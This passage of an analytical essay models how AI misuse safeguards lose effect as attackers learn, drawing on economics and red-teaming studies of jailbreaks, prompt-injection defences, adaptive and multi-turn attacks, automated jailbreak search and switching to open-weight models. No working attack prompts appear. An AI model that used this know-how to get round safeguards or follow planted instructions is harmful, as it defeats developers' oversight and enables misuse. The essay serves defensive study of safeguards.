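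### Learning the risk and learning a way round

The number k combines two kinds of learning. Attackers learn the true chance that the developer will block or catch them, and they may also find a way round the safeguard, such as a prompt that the classifier misses.

Attackers' estimate of their chance of being caught is closer to expected inflation than a way round the safeguard is. The estimate is a belief about something the policymaker sets, an announcement can change it overnight, and experience can correct it upward or downward. Attackers cannot get a way round the safeguard just by revising their beliefs, and they may never find one.

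*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) extends strategic classification by separating the risk of being caught from the cost of evasion. In its example, a loan applicant can either earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or lie about assets, at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught lying ends up 2 units worse off than one who is accepted. If the lender catches 5% of such lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. Above a 20% detection rate, lying costs more than the credential, so the applicant earns the credential instead. At 40%, for example, lying costs 1.0.

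Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that applicants know the chance of detection before they act. Suppose instead that applicants have to learn it, and that each period they close 30% of the gap between their estimate and the true chance. An applicant who first estimates the chance at 40% when it is really 5% will lower the estimate to about 30%, then 22%, then 17%, and will then start lying. This is a surprise effect in the Friedman-Phelps sense, because the lender gained from a mistaken belief and lost the gain when experience corrected it.

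But applicants can also underestimate the risk. An applicant who expects 5% when the truth is 40% lies at first, raises the estimate to about 16% and then 23%, and stops lying. Here the effect of the audits grows as people learn about them. The misuse model cannot produce this result because it assumes that learning always helps the attacker. That assumption is reasonable for workarounds but poor for the risk of a ban if attackers underestimate it at first.

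*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using a model based on a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The model's agents attack only if the expected benefit outweighs the danger they perceive. The model doesn't include learning, but the paper notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would perceive less danger, so deterrence would fade unless detection was sometimes real and visible. Making records impossible to alter removes the benefit of attacking, so even a small perceived danger prevents it, and the safeguard depends much less on what attackers believe.

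Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, for fully informed people, only the chance of detection multiplied by the loss matters, so rare, severe penalties deter as well as frequent, mild ones when that product is the same. People who are still learning may respond differently. If the chance of being caught is 1% per attempt, about 37% of those who make 100 attempts will never be caught and, judging by their own experience, will see no risk.

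Audits may not stop all cheating, even once people have fully learned the audit rate. Because inspection is costly, the best uniform audit rate in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model deters only the people with the most to lose. By the same logic, a long-run misuse rate above zero doesn't prove that a safeguard was a mistake.

### Performative prediction and the path of adjustment

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a broader theory about predictive models that change the data they are later used on. For instance, a navigation app that recommends a quiet road may fill it with traffic. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the main difference from strategic classification is that performative prediction assumes only that people's behaviour changes smoothly when the deployed model changes, rather than starting from what they want. It can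 therefore also cover casual misusers who gradually leave without weighing their options.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see this work as the start of the change in economic theory that included Muth's rational expectations.

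They split the error of a newly deployed model into its error on people who behave as they did before and the change in error caused by people's reaction to the model. In the worked example, the new safeguard would leave 20 harmful uses per million if attackers carried on as before, and their reaction adds 60, for a total of 80. At best, a static test can measure only the 20.

Developers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining on new data. Under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly people react to the model, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best one for the data that result from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It may still be a poor choice, because a stable filter could handle the attacks it provokes as well as any filter can, while a different filter would have provoked fewer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner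 compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a developer sees there contain no sign that a better model exists.

The basic theory has no expectations lag, so deploying the same model always produces the same response, however long people have had to get used to it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory, so that behaviour depends on the past as well as on the current model. In one example, a fixed fraction of the population's behaviour moves to the new response each period and the rest stays as it was. If that fraction is 0.3, and misuse is 20 before attackers adapt and 80 afterwards, this gives the same sequence as the table, shifted by one period. So k = 0.3 could mean that every attacker has learned 30% of what there is to know, or that 30% of attackers have learned everything.

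In another of their examples, separate groups catch up one after another. With five equal groups, misuse would rise by 12 each period and then stop abruptly at 80. Someone watching the steady rise could not predict where it would end.

Memory makes retraining harder too. Brown and colleagues construct a case in which retraining converges if people respond only to the current model, but not if they also respond to the past. They also study a developer who waits for people to finish adapting before each retraining. In the example with separate groups, waiting takes about as long overall and needs fewer retrainings. With misuse, the rate would rise while the developer waited. A developer who retrains every day avoids that, but never observes the long-run misuse rate of any single version.

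Accounting for gradual adjustment can improve outcomes. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) used data from a San Francisco trial of variable parking prices to simulate drivers who respond slowly. Setting prices with that slow response in mind lowered expected costs for both the drivers and the institution setting the prices.

Numbers like L have rarely been measured, even outside AI. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that drivers might adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants might take years to adjust to a new lending model. They know of no study that has deployed a series of models on a real population and recorded how people reacted to each. Such a study could be very expensive or even unethical, so researchers generally choose a formula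 for the reaction and test their methods on that.

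## How attackers differ from wage-setters

In the misuse model, attackers learn about a safeguard the way wage-setters learn about inflation. Real attackers differ from wage-setters in several ways, some of which make a safeguard's gain fade faster or further than the economic argument suggests, and some of which make it last.

### Costs that remain after learning

Workers can cancel out the inflation they expect by adding it to their pay demands, but an attacker can't cancel out an identity check just by expecting it. Knowing exactly how the check works doesn't give them a false passport. Under the theory, misuse therefore won't necessarily return to its old level, and the safety gain should fade less than a gain in employment does.

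How much a safeguard slows an experienced attacker depends on whether the attacker has to overcome it once or for every project. Suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers. If finding a jailbreak takes six hours and using it takes no time, the safeguard adds six hours to the attacker's first project and nothing to later ones. If the developer bans an account after every tenth harmful answer, and setting up an account takes an hour, every project needs six accounts and takes six more hours, however experienced the attacker is. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows two terms from military strategy for ways of discouraging harmful use: denial makes it harder, and punishment makes it riskier. Both can keep working after attackers understand them, as long as the obstacle or threat is real.

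Some safeguards do not hinder people who understand them, which is as close as misuse gets to the pure Friedman-Phelps case. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, is just an ordinary email. The malicious part is in the link or attachment, which the model never receives. A refusal rule may stop people who openly ask for a phishing email, but only until they learn to ask for a friendly message about an unpaid invoice.

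### Casual misusers who never try again

A worker who ignores 5% inflation loses 5% of real pay every year, so nearly all wages eventually adjust. But a casual misuser who gives up after one refusal loses very little. The closest parallel in economics is Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's argument that firms ignore inflation when it is too low to matter to them.

Suppose for every million requests, 70 casual and 30 determined misusers want something harmful, and without a safeguard all of them get it. A new safeguard stops 90% of each group. Casual misusers try once and leave, and similar people replace them. Determined misusers keep trying, and each period 30% of those still blocked find a way past the safeguard.

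| Periods since launch | Casual misuse | Determined misuse | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 16.8 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 25.5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 29.2 | 36.2 |
| Long run | 7 | 30 | 37 |

Misuse falls by 90 at launch, and 63 of that reduction is permanent. If a safeguard stops both groups equally well and only determined misusers adapt, the lasting share of the gain equals the casual share of misusers, here 70%. Anyone who fitted the misuse model to these totals would attribute the lasting 63 to the cost effect, even though the safeguard no longer hinders a determined attacker who has found a way through.

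Counting harmful uses may overstate the safeguard's long-run benefit. If each determined misuse does ten times as much harm as a casual one, total harm is 370 units before the safeguard, 37 at launch and 307 in the long run. Harmful uses have then fallen by 63% in the long run, but harm has fallen by only 17%.

### One search, many copies

Wage-setters revise their forecasts a little whenever new price figures appear, and a partly correct forecast is still useful. Attackers search for a method that either works or doesn't, so they adapt in jumps.

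In the misuse model's worked example, misuse is 20 per million at launch and 80 once attackers have learned the safeguard. Suppose instead that each period brings a 30% chance that somebody finds a bypass, which everyone then uses at once. Misuse stays at 20 until that happens, then jumps to 80. The chance that the bypass has been found is 30% after one period, 51% after two and 66% after three, the same as the values of k in the smooth version. The smooth curve therefore describes average misuse over many safeguards, but not the sudden jump that occurs in each one.

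Jumps don't change how much of the gain fades, but they make the timing hard to predict. If the chance of a discovery is 30% per period, the probability of ten periods in a row without one is only 3%. If the chance is 2%, that probability is 82%. A long spell without a discovery is therefore decent evidence that the search is hard, but much weaker evidence that it will fail, since even at 2% a discovery is more likely than not within 35 periods.

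Having more people search for a jailbreak makes it more likely that at least one finds it, and the others can then copy it without doing the work themselves. If each searcher has a one in a thousand chance per period, ten searchers have about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, and a thousand have a 63% chance. In wage-setting, every worker who forecasts inflation correctly still has to persuade an employer to pay more, even if other workers have already done so.

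Attackers can also use software to search for jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as attackers against other models in more than 600 pairings. More capable attackers did better, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Stronger open-weight models should therefore make jailbreaks easier to find in models already in use, though not necessarily in newer ones.

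Copying makes the gain fade faster, and more of it is lost because copying reaches people who would never have searched for a bypass. If half of the 63 casual misusers in the example would use a bypass they saw on a forum, long-run misuse is 68.5 per million instead of 37, and only 35% of the initial gain lasts. Clymer and colleagues leave this effect out when they simulate a sudden universal jailbreak, because they assume that the number of attempts stays the same. They do warn that a month is too long for a developer to take to respond if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

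Copies don't always work well, however. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, reported in June that criminals routinely complain about the restrictions on leading models. Jailbreak prompts still circulate, but according to IT Brief UK's account of the research, the restrictions make results inconsistent and interrupt the criminals' work. Copying isn't always free, either. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell jailbroken models, and a seller has good reason not to give the method away. Publishing a method for free can also alert the developer, who may then repair the safeguard.

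### Attackers want the safeguard to fail

A union asks for higher pay so that its members can keep up with prices. This may disrupt the central bank's plans for employment, but that isn't the union's aim. Attackers gain directly when a safeguard fails, so they look for its weakest point. Individual attackers can also matter more than individual forecasters. Inflation depends roughly on people's average expectations, so one unusually good forecaster barely affects it, while one unusually good attacker can affect misuse a great deal, particularly if others copy the method.

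Attackers also have a reason to hide what they know. Central banks can ask people what inflation they expect, and few people have a reason to lie. An attacker with a working bypass may lose it if the developer finds out. The developer may therefore not see some of the fading, and the fading will probably be faster and more complete than if attackers were indifferent to the safeguard.

A realistic test needs testers with the same motive as attackers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays its testers large sums for getting past the safeguards, gives them at least as much information as a real attacker has, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

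Most attackers presumably care more about money or some other result than about beating a particular safeguard. If they can get the same result more easily another way, they have no reason to keep attacking that safeguard.

### Displacement to open-weight models

Displacement is misuse that moves to another model, service or method instead of stopping. An attacker can often switch to an open-weight model or a service with looser rules, while few workers can switch to another currency when prices rise.

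Suppose the 30 determined misusers are willing to spend different amounts of time, spread evenly from zero to ten hours. Getting past the safeguard takes eight hours even for someone who knows how, so 24 of them would give up if they had no alternative. Now suppose an equally good open-weight model takes one hour to set up. Only three give up, and the other 27 switch to it. The developer records a fall in determined misuse from 30 to zero, while misuse in the world falls from 30 to 27. Strengthening the safeguard would not reduce misuse any further, because the misusers would still take the quicker route.

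The result changes considerably if the open-weight model is a poorer substitute that can do only a third of the jobs. Nine of the ten misusers with those jobs carry on by using it. Of the other 20, only four are willing to spend eight hours getting past the safeguard. The number of misusers falls from 30 to 13.

So a lot depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In hacking tests in mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) likewise found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model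 from February. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI measured an average of four months from January 2026, while CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. On a single public test, the gap can seem to disappear. For example, GLM-5.3 beat the best American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as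 good at hacking* (2026).

A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models can still determine whether an attack is possible. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its open-weight release, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best closed models exploited about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 exploited none that way. An attacker who needed that result in July had no open-weight substitute of this kind. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, although it started from security fixes that were already public.

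Where a substitute model is good enough, little else stops attackers from switching to it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Price also favours switching. A long simulated attack cost the AI Security Institute about $85 with either of two Claude models, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

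Some criminals seem to be switching models. One forum post in ReliaQuest's research called GPT models "unusable for a long time now", and IT Brief UK reports a shift in preference towards open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. But others have stayed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only a subset of its bans. None of these sources shows what proportion of attackers move, a question that older fields such as policing have studied more carefully.

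If open-weight models stay about six months behind, a perfect safeguard on a closed model keeps any particular ability from attackers for about six months. Closed models improve in the meantime, so the developer is always withholding roughly the latest six months of progress. The AI Security Institute describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. The gap could narrow as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The more developers can afford to build a given ability, the more likely one of them is to release it without safeguards.

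### Attackers who learn to give up

In the earlier audit example, applicants who underestimated the chance of detection lied at first and then stopped. Attackers who underestimate how hard a safeguard is to get past can likewise attack at first and then stop.

Suppose each try takes an hour and success is worth ten hours of work. An attacker who knows nothing about the safeguard might estimate the chance of success on the next try as (successes + 1)/(tries + 2), a standard rule for small samples. This estimate starts at one half and falls to 1/11 after nine failures, when another try no longer looks worth an hour. If the true chance is 4%, about 31% of such attackers succeed within nine tries and the rest give up. Newcomers who hear about those failures may start with a low estimate and never try. Misuse then falls further as people learn, the opposite of what the misuse model predicts.

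Another forum post in ReliaQuest's research fits this pattern. It complains that "even the smartest model will be useless" to criminals who can't bypass its restrictions. The post is weak evidence, because people with a working bypass have less reason to post, and people who give up on one model may switch to another. Any discouragement could also end quickly if someone posted a reliable jailbreak on a forum. AI Snake Oil suggests that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter attackers too, but notes that developers disclose too little about their monitoring for anyone to know how well it works.

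### The strongest cases for full reversion and for lasting gains

Safeguards against help with hacking are probably the best candidate for full reversion. Many people are searching for bypasses, they can copy what others find, and cheap open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed in June with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments and companies can no longer confine hacking abilities to harmless users. The debate in the title was about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking skill.

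This argument is convincing for determined attackers over a year or more. It is less convincing over a few months, as the Kimi K3 results show, and that may be enough time to repair a lot of software. It also has little bearing on casual misusers, who are unlikely to set up their own model after one refusal.

There is a separate dispute about how much harm depends on the model at all. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability, became freely available. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous about it. One reason Lambert gives is that an attacker with a working attack on Firefox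 still has to get a victim to visit the right website. If this is right, safeguards prevent less harm to begin with, so less is lost when their gains fade.

The case for lasting gains looks strongest for biological weapons. Few people want to build one, and the work involves many questions over weeks or months, which gives more chances to detect them through monitoring. Jailbreaks can also be hard to find, as the AI Security Institute's search of more than seven hours showed. But hobbyists look for jailbreaks too, so many people may be searching even if few want to build a weapon.

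A bigger problem is that attackers can switch to a less guarded model. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. AI Snake Oil argues that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials and growing and spreading the organism, not finding information. If so, misuse could stay rare for years because laboratory work is difficult, and people would wrongly credit a safeguard.

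Safety gains would disappear entirely only if casual misusers came back, and there is little reason to expect that unless the workaround is trivial. Gains against determined attackers would last only if no good substitute appeared, which is hard to count on after 2026. For most kinds of misuse, losing part of the gain seems more likely than losing all or none of it.

### When theory predicts full, partial or no fading

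A short formula covers all of these cases. Let D be the share of the initially prevented misuse that came from determined attackers. Let x be the share of those attackers who later succeed by any route, including another model, and y the same share for casual misusers. The fraction of the initial gain that eventually disappears is

Dx + (1 − D)y

The gain fades fully only if x and y are both one. That happens when a workaround takes almost no effort to use, even casual misusers learn it, and the developer doesn't block it. Rewording a request for a phishing email comes close to meeting these conditions. An equally good and convenient substitute would have the same effect on total misuse, though the developer's own figures would still show a gain.

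Safety gains fade only partly when some people never return or when attacks still take effort after attackers have learned how to do them. If D is 0.3, no casual misusers return, and an attack still takes two hours, which deters a fifth of determined attackers, then x is 0.8 and the formula gives 24%. If someone posts a jailbreak that takes no time to use, and it brings back every determined attacker and half the casual misusers, the formula gives 65%.

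The safety gain does not fade if x and y are both zero, either because the search never succeeds or because every route, including the best substitute, takes more resources than anyone will commit. The gain can grow if attackers at first underestimate the safeguard and their failures discourage others from trying.

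## How quickly adaptive attackers defeat safeguards in tests

How much of a safeguard's gain fades depends heavily on the share of determined attackers who eventually get through. Nobody has measured that share for a deployed model, but researchers have measured how often persistent attackers succeed in tests and how long they take.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 recent defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

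Three of the defences add carefully worded instructions to the model's prompt, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 95% of the time. Another three train the model on known attacks, and attacks on these succeeded 96%, 100% and 100% of the time. Four are separate filters. Three of them let through at least 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The remaining two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on the attacker not knowing a detail of the check. Attacks on MELON succeeded up to 95% of the time, and attackers could redirect a model protected by Data Sentinel about as well as an unprotected one.

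Three of the four kinds of attacker were programs that used the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. They were based on gradient calculations, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people, competing for $20,000 in prizes, who beat all 40 of their challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the evolutionary search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

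Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads while working for somebody else. Only two concerned users seeking harmful help, though attackers beat both defences between 96% and 100% of the time.

### The Lucas critique in miniature

Nasr and colleagues tested several of the defences with the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using both a fixed attack and the adaptive search program. They also tested the model with no added defence.

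| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The zero attack success rates for MELON and PIGuard are correct, but they were measured against attackers who had not responded to the defence. They did not predict how often attacks would succeed once attackers could see what failed and change what they sent. This is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique, and a developer who relies on the zero rates is making the same mistake as Sargent's football statistician.

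However, comparing the fixed and adaptive columns exaggerates the effect of adaptation. Success rises from 30% to 100% even with no added defence, so the search program was also a better attacker in general. A fairer comparison is between each defence and the undefended model facing the same attacker. MELON reduced the success rate by 100% against the fixed attack but by only 11% against the adaptive search, and PIGuard reduced it by 100% and 29%. In the terms of the misuse model, about a tenth of MELON's effect and three-tenths of PIGuard's remained.

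PIGuard did better, but the model it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like this would stay as robust if their makers tuned them to an acceptable number of false positives.

The defences also made attacks somewhat slower. With PIGuard, the median number of tries before the first success rose from 13 to 46. This understates the added effort because it leaves out scenarios in which the program still had not succeeded after 800 tries. Still, a program can make 46 tries quickly, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

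Keeping the defence's design secret added little protection. Against MELON running on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information.

The attacking program did badly against Data Sentinel at first and then improved abruptly, while its score rose gradually against other defences. The same kind of attacker can therefore produce both the smooth curve and the sudden jump described earlier.

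Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, to test whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. Their study is therefore good evidence about the surprise effect but weak evidence about the cost effect. They also skipped defences in which the model decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material. Their attacks would nearly always have failed against these, because planted text cannot add new actions. This design works only for some tasks, but where it works, an attacker gains little from understanding it.

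### Attackers with several turns

The 2026 benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, has 21 scenarios in which one AI model attacks another and can change its approach after each reply. The attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn. With 15 rounds, it succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the pairing of models.

Some of this increase may come from repetition alone. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who ignored the replies would still succeed at least once in 15 tries 14% of the time. But the scenarios differ in difficulty, and repetition adds less if the early successes came from a few easy scenarios. Learning probably contributed, but these rates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

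The defending models treated every message as a new conversation, so the attacker never faced growing suspicion or a ban. A real developer can track users across messages and ban them. Real attackers, however, can choose which model to attack. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4, so an attacker with that goal would do better to choose Opus.

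Tests by Cisco, which sells security products, also found large differences between the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the gap was at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models. Three Amazon models went against this pattern, showing that more turns don't always help an attacker. One of them had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, about 8%.

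OpenAI now reports both fixed and adaptive tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures count only refusals by the model itself, and OpenAI adds classifiers as a further layer. If each try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time and Sol's more than 99% of the time.

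Comparing models on a fixed set of attacks can make the newer model look safer than it is. The fixed set in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of prompts designed to break earlier models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to score low. Attackers had not yet adapted these prompts to Astra. But Astra also improved on its predecessors in a test with adaptive attackers, where a model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so the gain isn't due only to the choice of prompts.

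### Hours of expert work

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two models, described earlier, the time its experts needed rose about forty-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The forty-fold rise comes from one test on each of two models, so it may not represent a general trend. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's attack team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that recent models from different companies took the team between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Given that tenfold range, the rise could partly reflect a difference between companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise as a change "between model generations", but the institute refers only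 to two leading systems.

The improvement was also narrow. Davies says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse. Davies thinks some models have become harder to attack more because of this effort than because they have become more intelligent. In a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

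In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

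The seven hours in 2025 were for biological misuse, the best-defended category, and the six hours in 2026 were for hacking, so the similar times don't show that safeguards stopped improving. If hacking safeguards had previously been as weak as Davies's ten-minute figure suggests, six hours would be a large improvement. Davies also says that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated methods. If attackers are improving, a constant number of hours means that safeguards are improving at about the same rate.

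The institute also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. The institute's testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate reports of what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

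### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has reported that the safety classifiers it uses against weapons-related requests withstood attacks for much longer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more selective version and opened it to public testing for about a week in February 2025.

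This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The first universal jailbreak took less than a week, even though participants averaged only about 11 hours each.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes the next generation of Anthropic's classifiers. After 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The new system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about one-fortieth as much computing power as the classifier Anthropic compared it with.

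These results can't establish that the new system is harder to break than the one in the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none would be about 63% in 1,700 hours and about 44% in the prototype's 3,000 hours. All three results are therefore consistent with a system that never became harder to break. The clearer improvements are that ordinary users face far fewer false positives and Anthropic pays less to run the system.

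These figures differ sharply from the AI Security Institute's. Davies says the institute's team also worked on Anthropic's classifiers and reported several attacks, which the two organisations fixed together. A specialist using methods built up over two years can evidently do in an hour what takes the average competitor many hours. The trials also differed in what testers knew and what counted as success, so hours from the two series are not directly comparable.

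### Reading success rates and hours together

Safeguards can take more effort to defeat even if attackers nearly always defeat them in the end. That eventual success would mean much of a safeguard's initial effect was a surprise effect, but a larger cost effect may remain if a jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes. If the time attackers will spend is again spread evenly from zero to ten hours, needing ten minutes would deter fewer than 2% of them, and needing seven hours would deter 70%.

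That calculation assumes that every attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If 200 attackers share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time averages about two minutes per attacker. The seven hours then mostly measure how long misuse takes to recover, and are a poor guide to its long-run rate.

Repairs can make finding jailbreaks a lasting burden again, because attackers must replace each one that is blocked. If the developer blocks each shared jailbreak after a week, the 200 attackers must together spend seven hours a week finding replacements, which is still trivial. If it blocks each one within a day, they must spend 49 hours a week, or about 15 minutes each, and they lose access whenever a search takes longer than usual. An attacker working alone would have to spend all 49 hours, more than a full-time job. Rising search hours are therefore good evidence of a growing burden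 on attackers when they work alone or repairs are fast, but much weaker evidence when a large group shares its methods.

The published times also don't show how many attackers would give up, because that depends on how long real attackers are prepared to spend.

### Ordinary misusers

Everyone in these tests was trying to break the safeguard, usually for money or as a job. The tests therefore provide almost no information about casual misusers, who ask once and leave. They can't show what share of misusers are casual, or how many of those would return if someone posted a jailbreak. Counts of jailbreaks in ordinary traffic provide more direct evidence on both questions.

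The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues gives some idea of how often a typical try succeeds. The crowd beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed. Without a defence, between 0% and 29% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model and the task. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding MELON cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. At those rates, a person would need about 9 tries on average without the defence and 250 with it. Many people would stop long before 250 tries, even though the defence is counted as totally defeated in the competition.

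In other pairings, attacks succeeded more often when a defence was present. People attacking a faster Gemini model succeeded in 9.3% of submissions with no defence and in 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, and participants were not told whether a defence was present, so differences in who attempted each challenge, or how much practice they had, may explain the result. The MELON comparison could be unreliable for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

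Expert tests can therefore be too pessimistic about casual misuse, or too optimistic if the experts' method later spreads to casual misusers.

### Whether AI shortens the lag

Automated search could shorten the expectations lag by replacing hours of skilled work with computing time. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, people as a group still did better than the search program. But in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Jain and colleagues also found that three AI models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone.

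*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues, derives a formula from more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models. For a given target, the formula predicts the attack success rate from the difference in capability between the two models. Attackers that scored higher on social-science questions also tended to succeed more often, so general progress in AI may produce better attackers even if nobody trains models to attack.

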